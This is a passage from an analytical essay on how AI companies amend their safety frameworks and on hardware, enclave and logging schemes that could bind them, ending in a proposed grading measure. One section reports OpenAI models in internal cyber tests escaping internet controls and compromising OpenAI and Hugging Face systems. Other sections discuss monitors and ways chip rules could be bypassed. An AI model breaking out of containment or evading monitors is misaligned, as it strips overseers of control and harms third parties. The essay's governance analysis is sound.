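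Earlier amendments fit the same pattern on a smaller scale. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and the new version of its policy extended the testing interval from three months to six. Some tests had also not been designed to show the required sixfold safety margin, and the new version dropped that number. In May 2025, eight days before Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 security standard, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves the standard had to stop. Anthropic explained each change, and some explanations are good. For example, rushed tests may well be worse. But a rule that Anthropic relaxes when it starts to restrict the company gives outsiders much less assurance than its text suggests.

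Amendments after February went partly the other way. Version 3.2, in April, gave the trust the power to demand an outside review of a risk report and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. For secrecy, version 3.4, in July, reduced the group that must see the complete reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Those employees can object if the public version leaves out something important.

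By July 2026 Anthropic had amended the policy eight times in less than three years, including five times in the previous five months. Based on Ginsburg and Melton's work, more amendments are likely.

None of this was amendment capture as defined, because no other party had ever agreed on the rules with Anthropic. The company had full control of the amendment path from the start and used it openly.

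In November 2026, shortly before its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a *Financial Times* report. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, and its chairman, Max Tegmark, condemned the company for racing toward AI that can build itself.

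### OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident

During internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026, several OpenAI models got around the controls that kept them off the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model. When OpenAI first disclosed its part in the attack, it promised to review the incident with the board's safety committee and the advisory group.

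On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had already changed its practices. It had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. Code written by its models now had to run in stronger isolation. A new system monitored all tool-using training and tests for models above a certain capability, using roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Staff were expected to stop the activity if the system flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they could not show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

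OpenAI announced these rules in a blog post without first amending the framework. It wrote that it would involve outside organisations and "evolve" the framework to bring the safeguards together, but gave no date. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* both called this a rewrite.

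A fast amendment path was useful here, since a 30-day wait would have delayed monitoring of models that had just broken into another company. But it also makes rules easier to remove. A rule that exists only in a blog post does not clearly fall under the framework's amendment procedure, so leadership could presumably drop it without asking the advisory group for a recommendation.

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the "Critical" level, and that it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards for that level. On 7 August 2026 it determined that a coming model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity. According to its August post, some Astra training continued under the strictest controls while many other workloads stayed paused. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI named Astra the first model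 to meet the Critical threshold under the existing framework, with stronger safeguards for release.

Whether OpenAI kept its word depends on what counts as specifying safeguards. If a public post with detailed requirements is enough, it largely did. But if the safeguards belonged in the framework, where the advisory group reviews changes and employees can report violations, a model reached the level before the rules for that level were in place. OpenAI's leadership also has the final say on whether the company kept its word.

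The people who apply a framework can also change. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among other teams. OpenAI denies having disbanded it. If the report is right, OpenAI would not have needed to amend its framework, because the framework assigns its duties to the advisory group and the leadership, which would both still exist.

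### What the law asks of a change

Some large developers now keep a second set of documents for regulators. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in 2026, explains how the company meets its legal obligations and includes a section on changes. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the head of safety systems, the chief information security officer and the general counsel are among those who can propose updates, and that OpenAI formally assesses the framework at least once a year. Anthropic also covers legal requirements in separate compliance documents and describes its scaling policy as voluntary.

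California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days, so it could follow new rules for up to a month before the public sees them. California's attorney general enforces the penalty, which the site TensorFeed puts at up to $1 million per violation.

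The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, requires faster disclosure but to a smaller audience. Signatories give the EU's AI Office access to the unredacted framework within five business days of confirming an update, with a changelog explaining how and why it changed. The office can ask questions, and the Commission can enforce the underlying duties under the AI Act, but developers don't need the Commission's approval before a change takes effect. New York's RAISE Act, as amended after its signing, is close to the Californian model.

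Legal duties therefore make changes harder to hide but not much harder to make. TensorFeed argues that developers can revise voluntary policies whenever they like but cannot "quietly walk back" a framework required by statute. But SB 53 would not have prevented Anthropic from abandoning its pause pledge. If the pledge had been in the statutory framework, Anthropic would have had to publish and justify the change within a month. In fact, it did both on the first day.

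Unlike the voluntary policies, the law lets an outsider punish a developer for breaking its own rules while they are in force. A company that wants to depart from its framework must change the text publicly or risk a fine. A $1 million fine probably would not deter a company that expects to earn billions from a model, though the publicity might hurt it more.

### Logs and enclaves

OpenAI writes its Model Spec, sets the limits within which developers and users can direct the model, and records changes in a public log on GitHub. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes the version of 29 October, which reorganises the document around five values, adds guidance on supporting human oversight, and removes most of the detailed instructions about style. That version came 72 days after the previous one. Publishing an amendment tells outsiders what a company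 now intends, but not whether the system they use has changed. OpenAI warns that its models don't yet fully behave as the document describes. It may amend the text with little effect on the models, or release a model that behaves differently without amending the text.

For AI systems, the closest existing equivalents to a rollup's published hashes cover the software that runs on servers.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, for example, processes AI requests that need more computing power than an iPhone has. Apple records the fingerprint of each version of the server software in a public log from which it can't silently remove entries. Before sending a request, the phone checks a signature from the server's hardware that identifies the software it is running. The phone sends the request only if that version is in the log. Apple also publishes the software images so that researchers can inspect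 them.

Apple therefore can't connect one user's phone to an altered server without leaving a record in the public log. It can still change the software for everyone whenever it wants, because it needs nobody's approval and the log imposes no waiting period. Researchers may need weeks to understand a new version that phones accept immediately. In rollup terms, Apple keeps its upgrade power, but any use of it is visible.

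Enclave systems can go further. An enclave is a part of a processor that runs a program in isolation, so that even the machine's owner can't read its data, and that can prove which program it is running. In the open-source system dstack, a separate service holds the keys an application needs to read its stored data. The service checks the enclave's proof and releases the keys only if the version's fingerprint is on a list of approved versions in a blockchain contract. The operator can install an unapproved version, but that version can't read the data.

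How much this limits the developer then depends on who controls the list. If the developer alone controls it, the contract adds only a public record. If a multisig that includes outsiders controls it, the developer needs their agreement, and if the contract has a timelock, the developer has to wait. The scheme also requires that the operator can't bypass the service that holds the keys and that the processor's secrets stay protected. Researchers have repeatedly shown that the second assumption is risky.

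Neither system checks whether an AI model is safe. A developer could use one to prove that a model's weights, filters and monitors are the ones that outside reviewers tested, and to prevent itself from replacing any of them without the reviewers' approval. The developer could still change the meaning of "highly capable" or decide that a rival's release justifies weaker protections, because people make those judgments outside the system.

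Anthropic intends to log all critical AI development activity centrally and have AI systems search the logs for security threats, suspicious behaviour by employees or models, and training that conflicts with the constitution it publishes for Claude. This could catch an employee who changes a model's rules without permission. It would not protect against changes approved by leadership, and outsiders cannot read the logs.

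The table shows who controls changes in each case. "Outside consent" means someone independent of the operator must agree before a change takes effect.

| System | Who approves a change | Outside consent | Notice | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | No; the trust is only consulted | Publication by the day it takes effect | None for outsiders; the trust chooses some directors |
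| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Chief executive or a delegate, usually after advice from an internal group | No | None required | The board can reverse the decision |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | OpenAI | No | Public changelog | Public feedback |
| Frameworks under California's SB 53 | The developer | No | Publication with reasons within 30 days after a material change | Fines for violations, enforced by the attorney general |
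| Frameworks under the EU Code of Practice | The developer | No | Full text to the AI Office within 5 business days after confirmation | Enforcement under the AI Act |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Apple | No | Entry in a public log before phones will use the new version | Phones refuse unlisted versions |
| Applications on dstack | Whoever controls the contract's list | Only if outsiders share that control | Public record; a delay only if the contract has one | Unapproved versions get no keys |

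## Which parts of the rating carry over to AI safety specifications

The rollup rating grades control over rules that contracts on Ethereum enforce. AI developers' safety frameworks have no such enforcement, but researchers have proposed hardware that would block operations that break an agreed rule. People would still need a way to change the rules, so these proposals are a good test of which rollup criteria an AI safety specification could use.

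### Rules that hardware enforces

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose that dangerous machines, such as DNA synthesisers, drones and AI chips, should act only after secure hardware has checked a proof that the action meets a formal specification. They call this a provable contract, which they describe as generalising blockchain smart contracts. Nobody would need to trust the AI system requesting the action, because a checker can reliably test a proof from any source with little computation.

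Since conditions change, Tegmark and Omohundro add a second layer, the provable meta-contract, which limits how people can create or modify the contracts below it. A meta-contract might lay down a voting procedure for updates, require contracts to obey local law or, at the highest level, encode basic human values. They don't specify who would vote, what majority would decide or how much notice anyone would get. They also don't explain who could modify the meta-contract itself, although that person would control everything beneath it. Hungary's four-fifths rule failed because two thirds of parliament could delete the rule itself. They do warn that technical safety work will not be enough if the first company to build superintelligence can capture its national government.

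*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a series of reports, proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. Opening the enclosure would erase its secret keys. The second processor could simply sign reports, for example that a model took less than a certain amount of computation to train. It could also enforce rules, such as refusing to continue training a large model that fails a safety test. The power to change the rules could lie with anyone from the chip's owner to "a quorum of states". The researchers are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to have weaker security and simpler rules.

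Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest a basic procedure for changing the rules:

1. A small set of approvers, probably major states or blocs, each hold a key. Chips accept new rules only if every approver has signed them.
2. Each set of rules expires after a fixed time, for example three months. A chip whose rules have expired locks down, so owners can't avoid a new rule by never installing it.
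3. If the approvers can't agree on new rules, a majority can extend the current ones. Otherwise any approver could threaten to shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

The power to extend the rules is also a way to amend them. Suppose three approvers sign a stricter set of rules, and two of them secretly extend the old set as well. Those two could then run the old rules in some of their data centres, where the chips could not detect that newer rules existed. Aarne and Petrie suggest making chips report which version they run, but an owner could claim that some chips got lost in transit. They also suggest keeping the approvers' keys in devices that number each signature and block conflicting ones, though they leave the details to later research.

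Petrie and colleagues, who include David Dalrymple, now think a safeguard that limits all future rules is most likely infeasible in early versions. Dalrymple's original idea included such limits, so that no update could ever make chips report to the authorities. These limits would require a formal definition of something like a "backdoor" and a bottom layer of software that nobody could update, which would have to be right the first time. Petrie and colleagues also doubt that people with the power to set rules would restrict themselves.

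The series' technical volume, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), allows for different signature thresholds for different updates. Replacing the whole system might take a supermajority, while changing a setting within an agreed range might take fewer signatures. An update could also change who approves later updates and how many approvers must sign.

### Finding the amendment paths

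The rollup rater's search works for AI specifications with little change. It starts from the check that constrains the system and traces everything that check relies on. Under guaranteed safe AI, this means the specification and the world model. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) ask that the world model cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, if feasible, err on the side of caution. A less cautious world model therefore constrains the system less.

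Suppose a specification caps the chance that an AI system causes a blackout at 0.1% a year. The world model gives a 2% yearly chance of extreme demand, and the system would fail in 10% of such cases. Its risk is 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.2%, which exceeds the cap. If someone lowers the estimated chance of extreme demand to 0.5%, the risk becomes 0.005 × 0.10 = 0.05%, and the same system passes. They may have good reason to revise the forecast, but a rater has to list everyone who can do so.

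A rater has worse sources for an AI specification than for a blockchain, though. Ethereum shows every account with power over a contract, but no register lists a company's power to reinterpret a clause, as OpenAI did with its safeguards for cyber risk. The rater's list of ways the specification can be amended will therefore probably have gaps, so the grade can only be an upper limit.

### Counting entities and vetoes

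The rules for counting independent parties also carry over. The sample code for approving updates in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* counts valid signatures until it reaches the required number and ignores repeat signatures from the same signer. But it would count a developer and its largest investor, or two agencies of one government, as two signers. L2BEAT counts all the keys of one organisation as a single member, which would fix this if the rater can find out who controls whom.

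Blocking minorities also work the same way. Aarne and Petrie write that a state needs n − k votes to block a decision that takes k votes out of n, but it needs n − k + 1. In a seven-of-ten vote, three refusals still leave the seven votes needed to pass. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a blocking share, since the others could otherwise agree on rules that slow down the kind of chip one state mainly uses.

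A veto has a different effect in AI than in a rollup, where refusing an upgrade usually leaves users with the code they accepted when they deposited. Refusing to change an AI rule can do harm, because a rule that was adequate last year may be dangerous once systems become more capable. Aarne and Petrie point out that when approval must be unanimous, the most risk-tolerant approver sets the risk tolerance of the whole system. If each approver independently has a 90% chance of accepting the evidence for a new restriction, three approvers all accept it 73% of the time, and seven approvers only 48% of the time. If five of the seven were enough, the restriction would pass 97% of the time. But needing only five votes would also make rules easier to loosen, which is a reason to set separate thresholds for tightening and loosening.

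A state could also abuse a veto. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that secretly finds a way to bypass the rules on its own chips and then refuses to sign any change to the rules. It would be the only state not bound by them, and the possibility alone might keep other states from joining.

### Notice for people who cannot leave

The exit window carries over for a developer's customers. If a developer announces a change 30 days ahead and a hospital needs 60 days to switch to another model, the hospital has an exit window of minus 30 days. But people who might suffer in a blackout or an epidemic caused by an AI system may never have dealt with its developer, and no amount of notice would let them escape the consequences. They need some other protection, which could be a veto, a delay or an automatic return to the earlier rule.

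A veto lets a body that represents these people refuse the change. Unlike an exit window, it doesn't depend on thousands of individuals acting in time, but how well it protects them depends on how independent the body is.

A delay is useful only if somebody can do something before it ends. For a body with the power to cancel a change, the rollup formula can be adapted:

net notice = delay − (time to examine the change + time to stop it)

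If a change is delayed for 30 days, and the outside body that can cancel it needs 15 days to examine it and 10 to call a meeting and decide, the body has five days to spare. For AI, examining the change will probably take longest, because reviewers have to work out what a new definition would permit in cases nobody has tried. If no outside body can cancel the change, a delay does little more than give the public a chance to protest.

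With an automatic return, a change lapses after a set time unless the approvers confirm it, so nobody has to organise opposition to end it. L2BEAT accepts the same mechanism for rollup pauses. Like those pauses, the change needs a cooldown before it can be repeated. If an executive could suspend a limit for 14 days and then had to wait 42 days before doing it again, the limit would be off for at most a quarter of the time. An automatic return restores the rule but doesn't reverse what was done while it was suspended. If a developer publishes a model's weights during the 14 days, it cannot get them back, so irreversible steps need a veto or a delay.

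Petrie and colleagues describe a way to give notice without an outside body. A chip owner commits its chips to a rule for a fixed time, and others can verify the commitment but even the owner can't revoke it. If owners always renew before the commitment ends, others can treat a missed renewal as a warning. If one-year commitments were due for renewal three months early, rivals would have three months to respond. Nobody could shorten a commitment already in force, whereas at Oasis the people bound by the delay could abolish it.

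### Errors that a machine can prove

Two contradictory rollup proofs allow a Stage 2 council to act at once. The AI equivalent would be two independent verifiers that disagree. Aarne and Petrie suggest a similar check for chips, in which two rival blocs would each build a processor to the same specification and the device would lock down if their outputs differed.

Contradictions would be harder to find between AI verifiers than between rollup proofs, because a verifier may give only an upper limit on a risk. If one verifier certifies that the chance of a blackout is at most 0.1% and another that it is at most 0.3%, both bounds may be correct. A verifier that finds no proof may not have searched for long enough. The two contradict each other only if their results are incompatible, such as a proof that the risk is at most 0.1% and a proof that it is at least 0.2%.

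Even a real contradiction between verifiers shows only that one of them is faulty, not that the drafters forgot a hazard. This part of the rollup rating therefore carries over only weakly to AI specifications, because it covers the component that is probably easiest to repair.

Observed outcomes can show that a world model is wrong. If the certificate puts the risk of a blackout at 0.1% a year and the system causes blackouts in two of the next three years, the chance of that under a correct model is about three in a million (3 × 0.001²). The parties could agree beforehand that such an unlikely result triggers emergency powers. Somebody would still have to report the blackouts and establish that the AI system caused them, which is easier to dispute than a comparison of two proofs. The test also doesn't help with a disaster that must not happen even once.

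### Nothing is locked in

A rollup's team can launch a second rollup with worse rules at any time, but it can't move the first one's deposits there without changing the contract that holds them. An AI specification doesn't restrict a developer in this way. The developer could keep its certified system in service and run an uncertified one on other machines without amending the specification, so a grade of the amendment paths would not change.

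Hardware rules would narrow this gap, since a developer can't train a large model without many chips. But Petrie and colleagues accept that such rules could govern only the most computation-intensive AI work, because determined people will always find some chips outside the scheme. States that can make chips could also leave the scheme by producing ordinary ones again, though that would take time and the other states could react.

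The states would then have to stay in the agreement out of self-interest. Aarne and Petrie model two rival blocs that can keep an agreement or break it and race for dominance. They conclude that the agreement could hold if a race carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, the first bloc to break the agreement has at most a 75% chance of winning, and winning is worth about one and a half times as much as the present balance of power.

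With these numbers, if the present balance is worth 1 and both defeat and catastrophe are worth 0, breaking the agreement is worth roughly 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.01, almost the same as keeping it. If catastrophe is worth −1 instead, breaking the agreement is worth 0.91, less than keeping it. The agreement's stability therefore depends on how much worse than defeat the leaders consider a catastrophe to be.

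### What existing grades measure

Several groups already grade AI safety work, but mostly for qualities other than upgrade power. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0, with no explicit model, to level 5, where the guarantee has to hold in every possible world, and they have similar scales for specifications and verifiers. These levels describe how much a certificate proves. They say in their definition only that "collective deliberation" should ideally decide the acceptable risk. A system could reach the top of all three scales while one company could still rewrite the specification on its own.

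*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), by Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, has seven criteria and 21 indicators, with grades from A to F. It suggests that raters could multiply weighted marks for effectiveness, adherence and assurance to get an overall score. Multiplication resembles the weakest-path rule in one respect, because a zero in any category makes the overall score zero. The weights would not affect the ranking, however, because doubling the weight on assurance, for example, would double every company's score. A rater who cared more about assurance would need an exponent instead. An easy amendment clause might lose a company marks on one or two indicators, but it would not pull down the whole grade as an instant upgrade path does for a rollup.

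SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored companies' frameworks on 65 criteria in July 2025. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), 0% meant that a framework did not mention the topic and 100% that the company had carried out the measures in an exemplary way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) uses a similar scale and gives 75% when a framework covers a topic in substantial detail with minor gaps. Because such scales reward thoroughness, a precise account of how the chief executive can change the rules without anyone else's approval could score higher than a vague promise to seek outsiders' consent.

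The best-known grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Its summer edition grades nine companies in six domains, which eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* lists as risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. None of these domains covers amendment. Anthropic came first with 2.66 points, a C+, since a B− starts at 2.7.

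The reviewers considered amendments, but only after companies had made them. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the seven-member panel accused companies of "moving the goalposts" and said the changes had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Yet Anthropic's safety framework received a B−, the highest grade in that domain, less than five months after the company withdrew its pause pledge. Both judgments may be correct, since a weakened framework can still be the best available. But a single grade can't show both that the framework's text is relatively good and that the company can change it alone.

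### A draft measure

The following measure is this text's own proposal. Nobody has adopted or tested it, and its thresholds are judgments. It records five facts about each amendment path, adapted from the rollup criteria:

| Recorded for each path | Rollup criterion it comes from | What had to change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent entities whose consent a change needs | Council size, threshold and independence | Almost nothing |
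| Net notice | Exit window | Counts the time an outside body needs to stop a change, not the time users need to leave |
| Outsiders' remedy | The user's freedom to leave | Replaced by a power to refuse, cancel or reverse |
| Whether the path can loosen the rule or only tighten it | Limits on emergency powers | Replaces the test for provable bugs |
| Whether the running system is bound by the rule | Deposits locked in a contract | Has to be checked separately, since nothing is locked in |

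Each path gets a grade of 0, 1 or 2, and the specification gets the grade of its weakest path:

- **Grade 0:** the path doesn't meet the conditions for grade 1.
- **Grade 1:** loosening the rule needs the consent of at least two entities independent of the developer, or an independent body can cancel the change and has at least 30 days of net notice. Outsiders can also check which version of the rule the running system follows.
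- **Grade 2:** loosening needs both the consent and the 30 days, and the system can't act on the looser rule until the process is complete.

An amendment path that can only tighten the rule doesn't lower the grade, provided that each change applies equally to every party and lapses within 90 days unless it is confirmed through the ordinary path. If changes could apply unequally, a leading company could use "safety" rules to hold back its rivals, which would also be amendment capture. A path that can change a notice period, a threshold or a list of approvers counts as one that can loosen the rule.

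Anthropic's and OpenAI's current frameworks would get grade 0, since each company can loosen its rules without anyone else's consent.

Larkfield, an invented developer, runs an AI system that controls a regional power grid. Its specification contains the 0.1% cap on blackouts. An enclave service releases keys only to versions of the system that a verifier has certified under the current rule. Outside bodies need 25 days to examine a change and stop it. The specification has three clauses about changes:

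| | Board vote | Emergency clause | Competitor clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it allows | Any change | The chief executive suspends the cap for 14 days, with unlimited renewals | The safety officer raises the cap if a rival runs a similar system with a higher one |
| Entities needed | 3: Larkfield, the grid regulator and a public research institute | 1 | 1 |
| Delay and net notice | 60 days; 60 − 25 = 35 days | None; −25 days | None; −25 days |
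| Outsiders' remedy | A consumer council can cancel | None | Complaint afterwards |
| Direction | Loosen or tighten | Loosen | Loosen |
| Running system bound? | Yes | No, any version gets keys during a suspension | Yes |
| Grade | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Larkfield's specification gets grade 0 despite its strict main procedure, because one executive can suspend the cap today and renew the suspension every two weeks.

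To raise the grade, Larkfield could rewrite the emergency clause so that the chief executive may only lower the cap or hand the grid to human operators, for 14 days at a time. That clause would then no longer count against the grade. Larkfield could also change the competitor clause to require 30 days' public notice, and to require the regulator and the institute to confirm the rival's release and agree to the higher cap. The specification as a whole would then be at grade 1, because the two consents are enough even though the net notice is only five days (30 − 25). Grade 2 would take a 55-day delay on the competitor clause, which gives 30 days' net notice (55 − 25).

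These clauses cover only the paths that Larkfield has written down. If its engineers refit the demand forecast every month, they could lower the forecast chance of extreme demand from 2% to 0.5% and let through a system that breaks the cap. The specification would then be at grade 0 again. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests a graduated threshold for settings, which could serve as one remedy here. The engineers could move the figure freely between, say, 1.5% and 3%, but would need outside consent to go further. At 1.5% the risk would still be 0.15%, so the system would still be rejected.

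### Objections

The most serious objection is that a high grade makes a bad rule hard to fix. At grade 2, Larkfield could tighten its cap within minutes, but a rule that is too strict would last at least 55 days. In a storm, every available action might exceed the cap, and the system would have to stop when the grid most depended on it. The human operators might then do worse than the system would have. Letting a company tighten rules quickly and loosen them slowly works for rules that are too weak, but it doesn't solve this problem.

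In Buterin's model, a human override is preferable while the code is still unreliable. A first specification for a power grid will surely contain more mistakes than a rollup's audited proof system, so grade 1, under which two outsiders can agree to a quick repair, may be the safer choice for years.

People will also disagree about what "looser" means. A workable definition is that a change tightens a rule only if the new rule permits nothing that the old one forbade. Many changes are stricter in one respect and looser in another, for example if Larkfield lowers its cap on blackouts and raises its cap on price spikes. The draft treats every change that isn't clearly a tightening as a loosening, which at least gives reviewers a default.

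The definition doesn't settle whose risk matters. Aarne and Petrie consider a ratchet under which chip rules could only become more permissive, because owners could refuse any update that didn't give them new options. This would protect owners from abusive new rules, such as a duty to report to the authorities. The draft's preference for tightening protects bystanders instead. A rater has to state which group's risk they are grading, since the same clause could get opposite grades depending on the choice.

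Developers would look for easy ways to meet the conditions, as some rollups did. Larkfield might fund the research institute whose consent it needs, or write a strict specification for one minor product and advertise the grade. The rater could count an institute that depends on the developer's money as part of the developer, and publish the share of the developer's systems that the specification covers.

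A grade of 0, 1 or 2 may also look more exact than it is. If outsiders needed 40 days to examine and stop a change instead of 25, Larkfield's board vote would leave 20 days of net notice, and its grade would fall from 2 to 1. Nobody has measured how long such reviews take. *Ethereum Settlement Score (ESS)* similarly argues that confident indicators and green ratings give too positive a picture of rollups. Publishing the five recorded facts next to the grade would let readers who disagree with the 30-day threshold apply another. It would also show differences among developers graded 0, which at first would probably be all of them.

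Finally, somebody could capture the rater. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung argue that companies should not "grade their own homework" and that governments should ultimately do the grading, with help from academics and civil society. But if governments hold the keys, as in the proposal for AI chips, they would be grading their own power. Campaign groups have interests too. Max Tegmark chairs the Future of Life Institute and co-wrote both *Provably safe systems* and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, so if his institute graded specifications of this kind, it would be judging an application of his own idea.

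The best protection is probably to limit the grade to facts that others can check and to have more than one rater. The rater's own criteria can also change. L2BEAT alone decides changes to its rulebook, so the rulebook would get grade 0 under the draft. A rater of AI specifications could do better by giving outside reviewers a veto over changes to its criteria. After a change, it should also keep publishing grades under the old criteria for a while, so that readers can tell whether a grade changed because the developer changed its rules or because the rater did.
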